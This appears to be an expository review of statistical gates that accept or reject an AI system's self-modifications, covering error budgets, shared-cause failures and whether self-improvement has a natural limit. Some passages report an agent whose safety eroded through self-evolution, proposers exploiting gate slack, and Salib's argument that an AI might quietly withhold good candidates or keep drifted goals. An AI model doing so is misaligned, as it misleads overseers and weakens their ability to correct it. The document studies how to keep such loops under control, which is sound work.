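# Safely accepting successive self-modifications in AI systems over long deployments

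## Self-modification and the decision to accept a change

A self-modifying AI system can alter its model's weights, the procedure that trains those weights, or the prompts, code and tools around the model. Such systems usually work in a loop. A component called the proposer suggests a change to the version now in use, the incumbent. Applying the change produces a modified version, the candidate, which a rule called the gate accepts or rejects. If the gate accepts the candidate, it becomes the incumbent for the next proposal. Otherwise, the current incumbent stays in use.

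Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, express the self-modification loop in symbols. Let Θₜ₋₁ be the incumbent before round t, Θ̃ₜ the candidate, and Aₜ the gate's decision, 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Then Θₜ = Θ̃ₜ if Aₜ = 1, and Θₜ = Θₜ₋₁ if Aₜ = 0. The gate therefore compares each candidate with the version that earlier decisions left in place. If it accepts a bad candidate, the standard for the next comparison drops, and a later change that only repairs the damage will count as progress.

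The most common gate, which Gao and colleagues call the greedy gate, keeps a candidate whenever its score on a held-out test set goes up. In the preprint *PACE*, independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026) argues that nearly all work on self-improving agents has focused on building better proposers and left this rule unexamined.

### A learning rate, from proposal to verdict

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) carried a small change through the whole loop. The first incumbent was an image classifier they trained for 90 passes over its training data at a learning rate of 0.1 (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). The proposer then trained three branches, each starting as a copy of the incumbent, for 20 more passes at rates of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. The branch at 0.1 was a control to show the effect of extra training alone. On a development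 set, the incumbent scored 64.6%, the control 67.1% and the 0.01 branch 76.3%.

That result made the last branch the candidate. Because the researchers had used those data to choose it, they needed new data to confirm that it was better than the incumbent. They froze the candidate, fixed the test in advance, and drew 25,000 images at random from a separate pool. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 of them, and only the incumbent was right on 954. The test ignored images that both got right or both got wrong, since these don't show which is better. If the two were equally good, each would have had a 50% chance of being the one that was right on any of the remaining 4,895 images. The gate required that, in that case, the probability of a split at least this lopsided be no more than 2.5%. The probability was about 2 × 10⁻⁴²⁷, so the candidate became the incumbent.

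The second round started from the adopted weights and tried rates of 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001. The branch at 0.001 beat the incumbent by 0.43 percentage points on the development set. But when the two disagreed on fresh draws, 401 cases favored the branch and 405 favored the incumbent, so the gate kept the incumbent. The threshold had also tightened to 0.83%, under a spending schedule that divides the total allowance for error among successive decisions.

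A final audit used 12,804 images that had played no part in either decision. The incumbent scored 77.35% and the rejected candidate 77.39%. The gate had rejected the candidate for insufficient evidence, without establishing that it was worse. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one run with two decisions cannot show how often such a gate errs over a long deployment.

### What a certificate covers

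A certificate is the evidence or proof that a gate requires. In the example, it concerned one frozen checkpoint (a saved set of weights), compared with one incumbent on one pool of images. It did not justify adopting "train at 0.01" as a standing rule. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so the unit of evidence for a claim about a training procedure is a fresh pair of training runs rather than a fresh image. Even then, the certificate concerns the procedure's average result, and any single checkpoint the procedure produces may still be poor.

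Many current self-modifying systems don't change their model's weights. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that rewrite their harness, meaning the prompts, code, tools and orchestration around a fixed language model. The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes its harness by editing its own code. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into model, memory, tools and workflow, and reports safety problems arising from changes to each.

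These parts interact, so a test of a new rule is evidence only of how it works with the other parts present at the time. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports that performance declined as individually validated rules accumulated in an agent.

The process that proposes changes may also be modifiable. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, handcrafted mechanism to generate its self-improvement instructions, while *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version that can modify its procedures for proposing and applying changes. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving the change beneficial, can modify even its search for proofs. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, put the evaluator, the access to test data and the record of the error budget already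 used in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite. A change to the goal or the acceptance rule then needs a separate justification, because any certificate issued under the old rule assumes that rule.

### Score, safety and successors

"Better" can mean that a candidate scores higher, that it meets a safety specification, or that it will choose good successors. A gate that tests for one of these may provide no evidence about the others.

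A change's score depends on which tasks are counted. In *Self-Healing Harness*, an external program replayed past tasks to decide whether to keep an agent's proposed change. Of the 383 rejections based on this replay, 211 (55%) involved changes that improved the failure that had prompted them but degraded behaviour the system was meant to protect. Testing only the original failure would have let all 211 through. Each round checked at most two protected cases, so the count includes only conflicts that showed up in those cases.

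Cai and colleagues give a condition under which a change that fixes some failures but may worsen other work still improves the overall score. Suppose the incumbent fails on a share Z of its work, the candidate's gains on that share add at least λ to the overall expected score, and its expected score on the rest changes by at most d on average. The overall gain is then at least λ − (1 − Z)d. With a failure rate of 20%, a contribution of 5 points and an average change of at most 4 points, the gain is at least 5 − 0.8 × 4 = 1.8 points. This bound is cautious because it counts any change on previously successful work as a loss.

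A safety specification states what the system must or must not do, whatever its score. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a software-engineering benchmark for three rounds and store the strategies it distilled, without changing its weights. Afterwards, with those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A gate that scored only the engineering tasks would not have measured this decline in safety. The figures come from one agent on one safety benchmark, though Shao and colleagues also saw safety fall in every model they tested that had trained on data it generated itself.

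The remaining criterion concerns a candidate's descendants. *Darwin Gödel Machine* assumes that a better coding agent is also better at improving itself, because self-improvement is a coding task. This is reasonable, but Wang and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement. They propose estimating that potential by aggregating the scores of the agent's descendants. This estimate still relies on benchmarks, so a lineage could score well while violating a safety specification throughout. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a successful first update leaves the new agent with no chance of generating another qualifying change. A gate that compared only the two agents' scores would accept that update, and would be correct to do so by its own criterion.

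### Error rates and what they are conditional on

Once the criterion is fixed, a gate can err by accepting a bad candidate or by rejecting a good one. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, formalises the trade-off with these quantities:

- The false acceptance rate δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts at decision n, given that the candidate is bad: δₙ = P(accept | bad).
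- Power is the probability that the gate accepts, given that the candidate is good: P(accept | good). Scrivens calls it the true positive rate.
- The horizon N is the number of accept-or-reject decisions in the deployment. It may be unknown or unlimited.
- The risk budget B is the total of the false acceptance rates allowed over the horizon, so that δ₁ + δ₂ + … ≤ B.

A false acceptance rate alone is not enough to judge a gate, because a gate that rejects every modification has a rate of zero but is useless.

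Papers define a "bad" candidate differently. Scrivens counts a candidate as bad if it is unsafe. Wu and colleagues count any candidate whose true score does not exceed the incumbent's, so a change with no effect is bad. Gao and colleagues count a candidate as unacceptable only if its true score falls by at least a given margin. False acceptance rates are therefore not comparable across these definitions.

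Both rates are also conditional, and neither gives the chance that the next decision goes wrong. That depends on how many bad candidates the proposer supplies. If a share π of candidates is bad, a given decision ends in a bad acceptance with probability πδ, and the bad share of everything accepted is

πδ / (πδ + (1 − π) × power).

The share of accepted changes that are bad depends on the mix of candidates as well as on the gate. If a gate accepts 5% of bad changes and 50% of good ones, about 9% of the changes it accepts are bad when half the candidates are bad, rising to about 91% when 99% of candidates are bad.

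A gate that accepts changes because of noise will keep accepting them even when no real improvements are available. ZayxShawn's experiments with small language models illustrate this. The models revised their own prompts for solving school-level problems, and the greedy gate decided which revisions to keep. In one set of runs, the proposals included one large improvement among noisy edits, and 30–42% of accepted changes brought no gain on a separate audit. In a second set, with no large improvement available, the gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them brought no gain. The comparison is imperfect because the models also answered with more randomness in the second set, and the audit used only 120 problems.

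Gao and colleagues report that, on average, 45.59% of the updates accepted by the greedy gate were inferior, compared with 2.78% for their own gate. Both figures depend partly on the proposer's quality, so they are not false acceptance rates in the sense above and would not carry over to a proposer with a different share of bad candidates.

### How errors add up

Suppose that each decision has a 1% chance of a bad acceptance, after allowing for the share of candidates that are bad, and that the decisions are independent. The chance of making N decisions without a bad acceptance is then 0.99ᴺ, which is about 50% after 69 decisions, 37% after 100, and 0.004% after 1,000. Statisticians call the probability of at least one bad acceptance the family-wise error rate.

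The result of this calculation depends heavily on errors being independent. They may instead share a cause, such as a flaw in a test that every decision relies on. If there is a 1% chance that the test has a flaw so severe that every decision ends in a bad acceptance, and no errors occur otherwise, each decision on its own still carries a 1% risk. But the chance of a run with no bad acceptances is now 99%, however long the run. In an intermediate case, there is a 10% chance of a flaw that makes the risk 5.5% per decision, and without the flaw the risk is 0.5%. The average risk per decision is again 1%.

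| Source of error | No bad acceptance in 100 decisions | No bad acceptance in 1,000 decisions | Expected bad acceptances in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 0.004% | 10 |
| Partly shared | 55% | 0.6% | 10 |
| Wholly shared | 99% | 99% | 10 |

The expected number of bad acceptances, in the last column, is the same in every row. When they share a common cause, a run is more likely to have none, but the runs that go wrong are much worse. If the flaw is wholly shared, 1% of runs go wrong, and each of those contains 1,000 bad acceptances. Whether this is preferable depends on whether one bad acceptance is already a catastrophe or the harm grows with their number.

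If errors share a cause, one error is also evidence that further errors are more likely. In the milder case, one confirmed bad acceptance raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 55%, and the risk at the next decision from 1% to about 3.3%. If errors were independent, that risk would stay at 1%. Only someone who can detect the error can make this inference, and detecting it calls for an audit on data that the gate does not use.

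Real loops have several such causes. ZayxShawn's greedy gate used the same 40 problems in every round, so a quirk in them could favour one bad edit after another. In the image-classifier run, both confirmation tests drew new random samples, but from the same pool of 49,968 images. If that pool misrepresents the images the system will meet in use, both results will be skewed in the same way. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, notes that the proposer may also exploit any statistical slack the gate leaves, and that an accepted edit can change the distribution of tasks on which the system is judged. Sengupta combines established statistical tests to address these problems but does not claim to prove that the combination is safe.

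The probability of at least one bad acceptance is never more than the sum of the probabilities of a bad acceptance at each decision, however the decisions depend on one another. Wu and colleagues use this bound to show that a risk budget of 5% keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, even when later candidates depend on earlier results. For this to work, each decision's false acceptance rate must hold given everything that has happened up to that point. Reusing test data can violate this condition, because a candidate shaped by past results on those data may look better on them than it is. Gao and colleagues correct for this by requiring more evidence from reused examples, and their guarantee assumes that the correction is at least as large as the bias.

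## Whether self-improvement has a natural stopping point

A risk budget has to cover every decision the gate makes. An operator could plan for a natural limit on the number of decisions, but Scrivens argues that there is none, because "a self-improving system has no natural stopping point".

### The argument from longer deployments

Scrivens uses this claim to justify defining self-improvement as safe if, over an unlimited run of decisions, the gate's false acceptance rates add up to a finite total while its power adds up to infinity. The first condition limits risk, and the second excludes gates that are safe only because they stop accepting modifications.

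Few would dispute that the definition must require some useful acceptances. Scrivens argues that any particular number, such as 1,000, would be arbitrary because how many are enough depends on the deployment. That is fair for a general definition, though the operator of a specific system may have good reason to choose one.

The next premise is that a long enough deployment can produce more accepted improvements than any number chosen in advance. A longer deployment brings more decisions, but it brings more accepted improvements only if the proposer keeps finding good candidates and the gate keeps enough power to accept them. Suppose the gate's power stays at 0.5, meaning that it accepts half of the good candidates, but the nth candidate has only a 1/n² chance of being good. Summed over an endless series of candidates, the gate's power is infinite, yet the expected number of good changes it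 accepts is 0.5 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.82.

Scrivens concludes that the gate must be able to accept infinitely many improvements. But every deployment, however long, may be finite, so the premises support only the weaker conclusion that the gate should have no built-in cap if nobody knows the deployment's length in advance. A gate whose power adds up to 8 across all decisions has such a cap, because it will accept at most eight good changes on average, however long it runs. Scrivens is right that a system with such a gate almost surely stops improving at some point. However, an infinite sum does not guarantee that a system will keep improving. If a coin toss at the start decides whether the gate accepts every good candidate or none, its power is 50% at each decision and adds up to infinity, yet the system never improves in half of all deployments.

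The argument also does not show that capability grows. Scrivens defines a good candidate as a safe one, whether or not it performs better, and counts how many candidates are accepted, not how much they improve the system. A system that switched forever between two safe and equally capable versions would meet the condition. The argument is a reason to design for an unlimited horizon, though all those decisions may not make the system more capable.

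"No natural stopping point" could in fact mean any of four things:

- There is no last proposal. After any number of changes, the proposer can suggest another.
- There is no best program. Whatever version is in use, a better one exists.
- The system has no reason to stop. Another change is always worth its cost and risk.
- Gains never run out. With enough changes, the total improvement passes any limit.

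Scrivens's argument requires only that there be no last proposal, which does not imply any of the other claims. Even this condition cannot hold on a physical machine, because b bits of storage can hold at most 2ᵇ different programs. A sequence in which each version is strictly better than the one before must therefore end. With 300 bits, however, the limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ versions, and any deployment would run out of time and energy long before reaching it.

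### Whether a best program exists

In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, a result now called the speedup theorem. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a blog post on results in complexity theory, states that for any computable amount of speed-up, there is a yes-or-no problem for which every program that solves it can be replaced by another that is faster by that amount on all but finitely many inputs. For example, there is a problem for which any program that takes t(n) steps can be replaced by one that takes log t(n). This reduces a million steps to about 20, and the new program can itself be replaced by a faster one. Asperti concludes in *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework* that computational problems need not have an inherent complexity.

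The proof constructs a problem whose solution depends on how the programs on a long list behave. A solver can save time by storing facts about the first few programs instead of working them out, and can save more time by storing facts about more programs. Each store is finite, but no general procedure can compute its contents. The faster solvers therefore form an incomputable sequence of increasing size (Hutter, 2000, *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*), and a self-improving system would have no guaranteed way to find the next one.

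The theorem implies little about practical tasks. It shows that some problems have no fastest program, but Blum also showed that others allow hardly any speed-up. It concerns running time, so it doesn't show whether a program could become more accurate or safer. It also allows exceptions for finitely many inputs, and a deployed system only ever meets a finite number. The total number of steps a program takes on those inputs is a whole number, so some program must achieve the lowest possible total and be a fastest program for that set.

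Computer scientists use the half-joking name "full-employment theorem" for a proof that no algorithm can do a particular professional job perfectly. The standard example concerns compilers, which translate programs into machine code. A compiler that always produced the smallest equivalent program would have to reduce every program that runs for ever without output to a one-instruction loop. Recognising all such programs would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

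Every program has a smallest equivalent, since lengths are whole numbers, but no general method exists for finding it. Compiler writers can therefore always find something to improve, though the improvement may be trivial. Given any correct compiler, they can pick a program that it handles imperfectly and add a special rule for that program alone. This makes the compiler better, and they can repeat it forever without helping anyone who uses other programs.

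Hutter offers what looks like a stopping point after all. His algorithm takes a program for a well-specified problem and spends 10% of its computing time going through proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that another program always gives the same answers within a stated time bound. It spends another 10% calculating those bounds for the input at hand, and the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest bound found so far. If p is any program with such a proof and tₚ(x) is its time bound on input x, the algorithm's running time is at most

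5 × tₚ(x) + dₚ × (the time needed to calculate tₚ(x)) + cₚ,

where the constants dₚ and cₚ don't depend on the input. When the bound is quick to calculate and the inputs are large, no program with such a proof can be much more than five times as fast. This doesn't contradict Blum's theorem, because Hutter considers only programs that someone could prove correct.

A system that adopted Hutter's algorithm could gain little more provable speed on very large inputs, but almost all the practical gains would remain. The constant cₚ doubles with each extra bit of proof length, so for a 1,000-bit proof, Hutter's formula allows a fixed overhead of more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter acknowledges that the constants are enormous and that the theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems. These include much of what people want from AI systems, such as a useful answer to a vague question.

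### Improvements without end, gains with a limit

Even if a better version always exists, the total improvement may be limited. Suppose the kth accepted change raises a score by 2⁻ᵏ, so the first adds a half, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. Every change improves the score, but the total gain after n changes is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is always less than 1. The first ten changes account for 99.9% of that limit.

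If a score has a maximum, as accuracy does, the total gain from successive changes is finite. If there is no maximum, the total may grow without limit even as each gain gets smaller. For example, if the kth gain is 1/k, the total eventually passes any number, but it grows slowly, reaching about 7.5 after 1,000 changes and 14.4 after a million.

A bottleneck can also limit total improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. The system's total compute is the sum of what the two processes use, so if their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, the overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. Suppose both start at 1, so that A is 0.5, and AI repeatedly doubles A₂. Overall efficiency rises to 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94 but never reaches 1, so even unlimited progress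 on one process at most doubles the efficiency of the whole system.

The limit on improvement differs widely between tasks. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the low-level code running on a chip is 50% efficient, it can become at most twice as efficient. By contrast, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a standard measure of prediction error fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. A test's maximum score limits how far that score can rise, but it doesn't show that the system will stop improving. Developers can replace a saturated test with a harder one and use the gate to evaluate further modifications.

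Shrinking gains give a reason to stop when each decision carries risk or takes resources. In the example where the kth change adds 2⁻ᵏ units, suppose each decision carries a 1% chance of an error that loses one unit, for an expected loss of 0.01. The sixth change adds about 0.016 and the seventh about 0.008, so the operator should stop after six, with 98.4% of the possible gain. A Gödel machine could in principle reach the same conclusion by proving that further search isn't worthwhile. Smaller gains also take more testing, because the number of test examples needed to detect a gain grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. Each halving of the gain therefore requires about four times as many examples.

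### Diminishing returns and feedback

In these examples, the size of each gain was fixed in advance. But a better system may also be better at finding the next improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls this effect "recursive gain": the successor that a system helps to build achieves a similar gain with less work, or a bigger gain with the same resources.

Cunningham and colleagues model how this feedback interacts with diminishing returns. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power required to train a system to a given level of capability. They ask how much faster new improvements arrive when efficiency rises by 1%, with human labour and computing power held constant. If the answer is less than 1%, the growth rate falls over time, which they call fizzling out. If it is exactly 1%, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. If it is more than 1%,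 progress accelerates without additional outside input.

Economists have found values well below 1% in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth has required more and more research effort. But growth can fizzle out in percentage terms without progress stopping. If algorithmic efficiency rises by the same amount every year, its percentage growth rate falls towards zero, yet it eventually passes any limit. *From Grind to Grasp* adds that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, because more contributors work in parallel and share their results.

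Diminishing returns limit total improvement only if the gains shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Otherwise, any limit must come from something else, possibly computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays constant, capability can't exceed T², however good the algorithms become.

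More capable systems may also bring in money for more computing power. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite. No physical quantity can grow infinitely, so the model must break down before then. The simulation is evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns for a while, but it can't show that there is no ceiling.

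### How far present systems improve themselves

AI systems now do a substantial part of AI research, but the feedback probably isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong it would need to be using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in effort yields the same percentage increase in efficiency. They also estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the feedback to sustain itself, each point would then have to raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

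The actual productivity gain may be about 9% per index point. In a survey that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that increase over the 16 index points separating Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI assistance. They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, so the true value would be below 9%. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and they believe the benefit per point has been increasing. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than assumed, and algorithmic progress hasn't kept pace, the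 threshold is higher.

Other evidence points to uneven ability. Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers, and Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Developers report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem but often fail at complex debugging. Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebases as of May 2026 and that human review had become a new bottleneck, so proposing changes has sped up more than reviewing them.

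*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that helping with research is different from running a reliable, sustained and largely autonomous process of improvement. A research note from METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation where two of the economics paper's authors work, lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out. It finds none of them overwhelming and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

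### Whether a system might decline to improve itself

All this assumes that a system able to improve itself would do so. The online essay *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* gives the usual reason, which is that being smarter probably makes it easier to get whatever one wants. The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, objects that a more capable successor may have different goals and so threaten the system that made it. He uses "fear" as a metaphor for how such a system would act in pursuit of its goals.

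In one example, an AI is rewarded in training for making paper clips. It makes them by bending metal, so it may learn bending as its goal. It then trains a successor on the same rewards, and the successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and learns casting as its goal. The successor is an improvement as measured by the reward, but it competes for the metal that the first system needs for its own goal. Copying the reward therefore doesn't copy the learned goal, which is spread across billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

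Whether the system would refrain from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising this risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and alignment the hardest. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were up to the AIs. He adds that AIs might cooperate to avoid an arms race that none of them wanted.

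Even if Salib is right, the system would only pause self-improvement until it solved alignment. If it learned to align its successors before it recognised the risk, it wouldn't pause at all. The argument is also weaker for changes that leave the system's goal alone. Salib describes the risk to a system that only makes its hardware faster as limited and relatively low, though he thinks even this could change its priorities.

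In the loops described earlier, people start the process and a separate gate accepts the changes. A reluctant system could still slow improvement by withholding good candidates, and to an operator it would look as if the proposer had run out of ideas. Salib also doubts that a system could protect itself by changing in stages and turning back if its goals drifted, because the changed version would want to keep its new goals. But an outside gate can restore the previous version whatever the new one prefers, provided the new one can't alter the gate.

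### Infinitely many acceptances or a finite target

Scrivens describes an infinite sum of power as the weakest condition that still excludes useless gates. It sets no minimum rate of acceptance. A gate that accepted every good candidate at decisions 1, 10, 100 and so on, and rejected everything in between, would satisfy it with at most seven acceptances in the first million decisions. Yet the condition also excludes some useful gates. In the 2⁻ᵏ example, a gate that closed permanently after ten changes would fail the condition, even though it had secured 99.9% of the possible gain.

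The alternative is to set a finite target, which consists of a number of decisions, a risk budget for all of them, and a minimum total gain. This measures what the operator wants more directly than a count of acceptances does. Scrivens replies that risk and usefulness also conflict over a finite horizon, but concedes that a statistical gate may be good enough for deployments of up to about 100 decisions with a generous risk budget.

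A company that plans to retire a product in two years can estimate how many updates it will consider, so it has little use for a guarantee that covers infinitely many. A finite target also suits an operator for whom accepting one bad update would be a catastrophe, and who would rather freeze the system than extend its run. The infinite condition makes more sense for a designer whose gate others will run for unknown periods. It also helps theorists compare gates, because it shows which ones have a built-in cap.

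A finite target limits risk only if the operator stops there. Suppose an operator allows a 5% chance of a bad acceptance over 100 decisions and renews that allowance for every 100 decisions that follow. If the periods are independent and each uses its full allowance, the chance of at least one bad acceptance over 20 periods is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though every period stays within its limit. An operator who expects to keep renewing should therefore set a single risk budget for an unlimited horizon from the start.

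## Dividing a finite risk budget over many decisions

A single risk budget can cover an unlimited number of decisions only if the gate's false acceptance rate falls as decisions accumulate. If the rate stays constant, however low, the sum of the rates eventually exceeds any budget. The same problem arises in testing a long stream of hypotheses. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) notes that a fixed threshold limits the error of each test but does not control how many errors accumulate.

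Suppose an operator plans for 100 decisions and divides a risk budget of 0.05 equally among them, which allows 0.0005 per decision. If every candidate is bad and the errors are independent, the chance of no bad acceptance in 100 decisions is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the operator then leaves the system running with the same threshold, that chance falls to 61% after 1,000 decisions and 0.67% after 10,000. The expected number of bad acceptances after 10,000 decisions is 5, compared with the 0.05 originally budgeted.

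A better proposer only delays a bad acceptance. If one candidate in ten is bad, the chance of no bad acceptance is 61% after 10,000 decisions, but after 100,000 it is again 0.67%. A constant error rate is tolerable in the long run only if bad candidates eventually stop arriving, and the gate's designers can't assume they will.

### What a finite sum guarantees

Let δₖ be the false acceptance rate at decision k, and let V be the number of bad acceptances in the whole deployment. Since V is a whole number, the probability that it is at least 1 can't exceed its expected value. That expected value is the sum of the probabilities of a bad acceptance at each decision, and each of these is at most δₖ. Therefore

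P(at least one bad acceptance) ≤ E[V] ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

This is the union bound described earlier, and it also holds for an endless series of decisions. Tian and Ramdas (2019) point out in *Online control of the familywise error rate* that the argument limits the expected number of errors as well as the chance of making any. With a budget of 0.05, there is on average at most one bad acceptance per 20 complete deployments.

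Assuming independence would gain the operator very little. With 100 decisions and a 5% limit on the family-wise error rate, the permitted rate per decision would rise from 0.0005 to 0.000513.

If the rates add up to 1 or more, the union bound gives no information, because every probability is at most 1. Two other results apply to any finite sum.

The first concerns the chance of no bad acceptance at all. If each rate δₖ holds whatever happened at earlier decisions, the chance of getting through N decisions without a bad acceptance is at least

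(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_N).

This product stays above some positive number forever if the sum of the rates is finite and no single rate equals 1. When the sum is finite, the rates after some decision M add up to less than a half, so by the union bound the factors after M multiply to at least a half. The finitely many factors up to M are all positive, so their product is positive too. If the sum is infinite, the product shrinks to zero, because 1 − x is at most e⁻ˣ, so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum. A gate that faces only bad candidates and errs at its full rate will then almost surely accept one.

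Independent errors satisfy the condition that each rate holds whatever happened before. Without some such condition, the result can fail. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two decisions will end in a bad acceptance. Each decision has a 50% chance of a bad acceptance, so the rates sum to 1, but the chance of no bad acceptance is zero.

The other result, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, holds however the errors depend on one another. By the union bound, the chance of any bad acceptance after decision m is at most δₘ₊₁ + δₘ₊₂ + …, which shrinks to zero as m grows if the sum of all the δs is finite. Infinitely many bad acceptances would require at least one after every m, so the number of bad acceptances is almost surely finite. Conversely, if the errors are independent and their probabilities add up to infinity, there will almost surely be infinitely many.

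A guarantee of finitely many bad acceptances is weak. It doesn't limit when the last one happens, and it allows a thousand of them, or a single catastrophic one. Scrivens's definition of safe self-improvement requires only that the sum of the rates be finite, and the paper is inconsistent about what follows. Scrivens writes in the introduction that a finite sum ensures a "positive probability" of never accepting an unsafe modification, which is correct when each rate holds given the past. But the formal definition describes such a system as "almost surely safe", which would mean that this probability is 1.

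A finite risk budget can still leave a bad acceptance likely. One of Scrivens's examples uses a budget of 1. If every candidate is bad and the gate errs independently at its full rate, the chance of accepting none of them is at most e⁻¹, or about 37%. An operator who wants a 95% chance needs a budget of about 0.05.

### Schedules for known and unknown horizons

If the operator knows how many decisions there will be, equal shares are the obvious schedule. If not, the shares have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. A convenient choice is δₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the middle terms cancel in the sum, so the total after n decisions is 0.05 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which approaches 0.05 but never reaches it.

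The table compares this schedule with some alternatives. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* uses the one that halves each share, and Yao and colleagues mention the one based on k to the power 1.6.

| Share for decision k | 1st | 10th | 100th | Total after 100 | Total after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05/100 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.05/(5.19k) | 0.0096 | 0.00096 | 0.000096 | 0.05 | 0.094 |
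| 0.05/[k(k + 1)] | 0.025 | 0.00045 | 0.000005 | 0.0495 | 0.049995 |
| 0.05/(2.29k¹·⁶) | 0.022 | 0.00055 | 0.000014 | 0.048 | 0.0499 |
| 0.05/2ᵏ | 0.025 | 0.00005 | 4 × 10⁻³² | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The schedule 0.05/[k(k + 1)] gives each of the first nine decisions more of the risk budget than an equal split of 0.05 over 100 decisions would, and each later decision less. The first nine decisions use 90% of the budget, and the 100th gets about a hundredth of an equal share. The schedule therefore suits a proposer that offers its best modifications early.

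A lower threshold requires more evidence, but the increase can be modest. Under standard bounds, the number of test examples needed to confirm a given gain grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/δₖ. The 100th decision needs about 3.3 times as many examples as the first under 0.05/[k(k + 1)], and about 20 times as many under 0.05/2ᵏ. A gate that can't collect the extra examples loses statistical power, so it is more likely to reject a real improvement.

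The harmonic schedule, 0.05/(5.19k), is a compromise for a horizon of 100 decisions. Its shares shrink too slowly to have a finite sum, so it still needs a declared limit on the number of decisions. Running it for 10,000 decisions would nearly double the risk, whereas equal shares would multiply it by 100. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced a variant in *SGM*, the first version of their paper on the Statistical Gödel Machine. The variant counts only the candidates that reach a confirmation test. When they added an artificial gain of four percentage points to candidates at confirmation, the run with the variant accepted the improvement and the run with the ordinary harmonic schedule missed it. However, the two runs held their confirmation tests in different rounds, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference. In their 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues claim no general advantage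 for the variant. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* adopts it for agents that edit their own harness, and the paper's gate keeps the incumbent once the budget runs out.

Medical researchers face the same choice in platform trials, where new treatments can join a study at any time. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (Yao, Robertson and Jaki, 2026) explains that equal shares require a known maximum number of treatments. A decreasing schedule doesn't, but it tests treatments that join later at stricter thresholds. The halving schedule in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise covers an endless sequence of self-modifications.

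One statistical method for making a risk budget last longer, which Tian and Ramdas call online fallback, works by reassigning a test's share of the budget to later tests when the test accepts a candidate. This is safe because accepting a candidate that really is better causes no error, and if the candidate isn't better, the error that the budget was meant to prevent has already happened. The method works however the tests depend on one another. In simulations, it helped noticeably only when the good candidates were clustered at the start.

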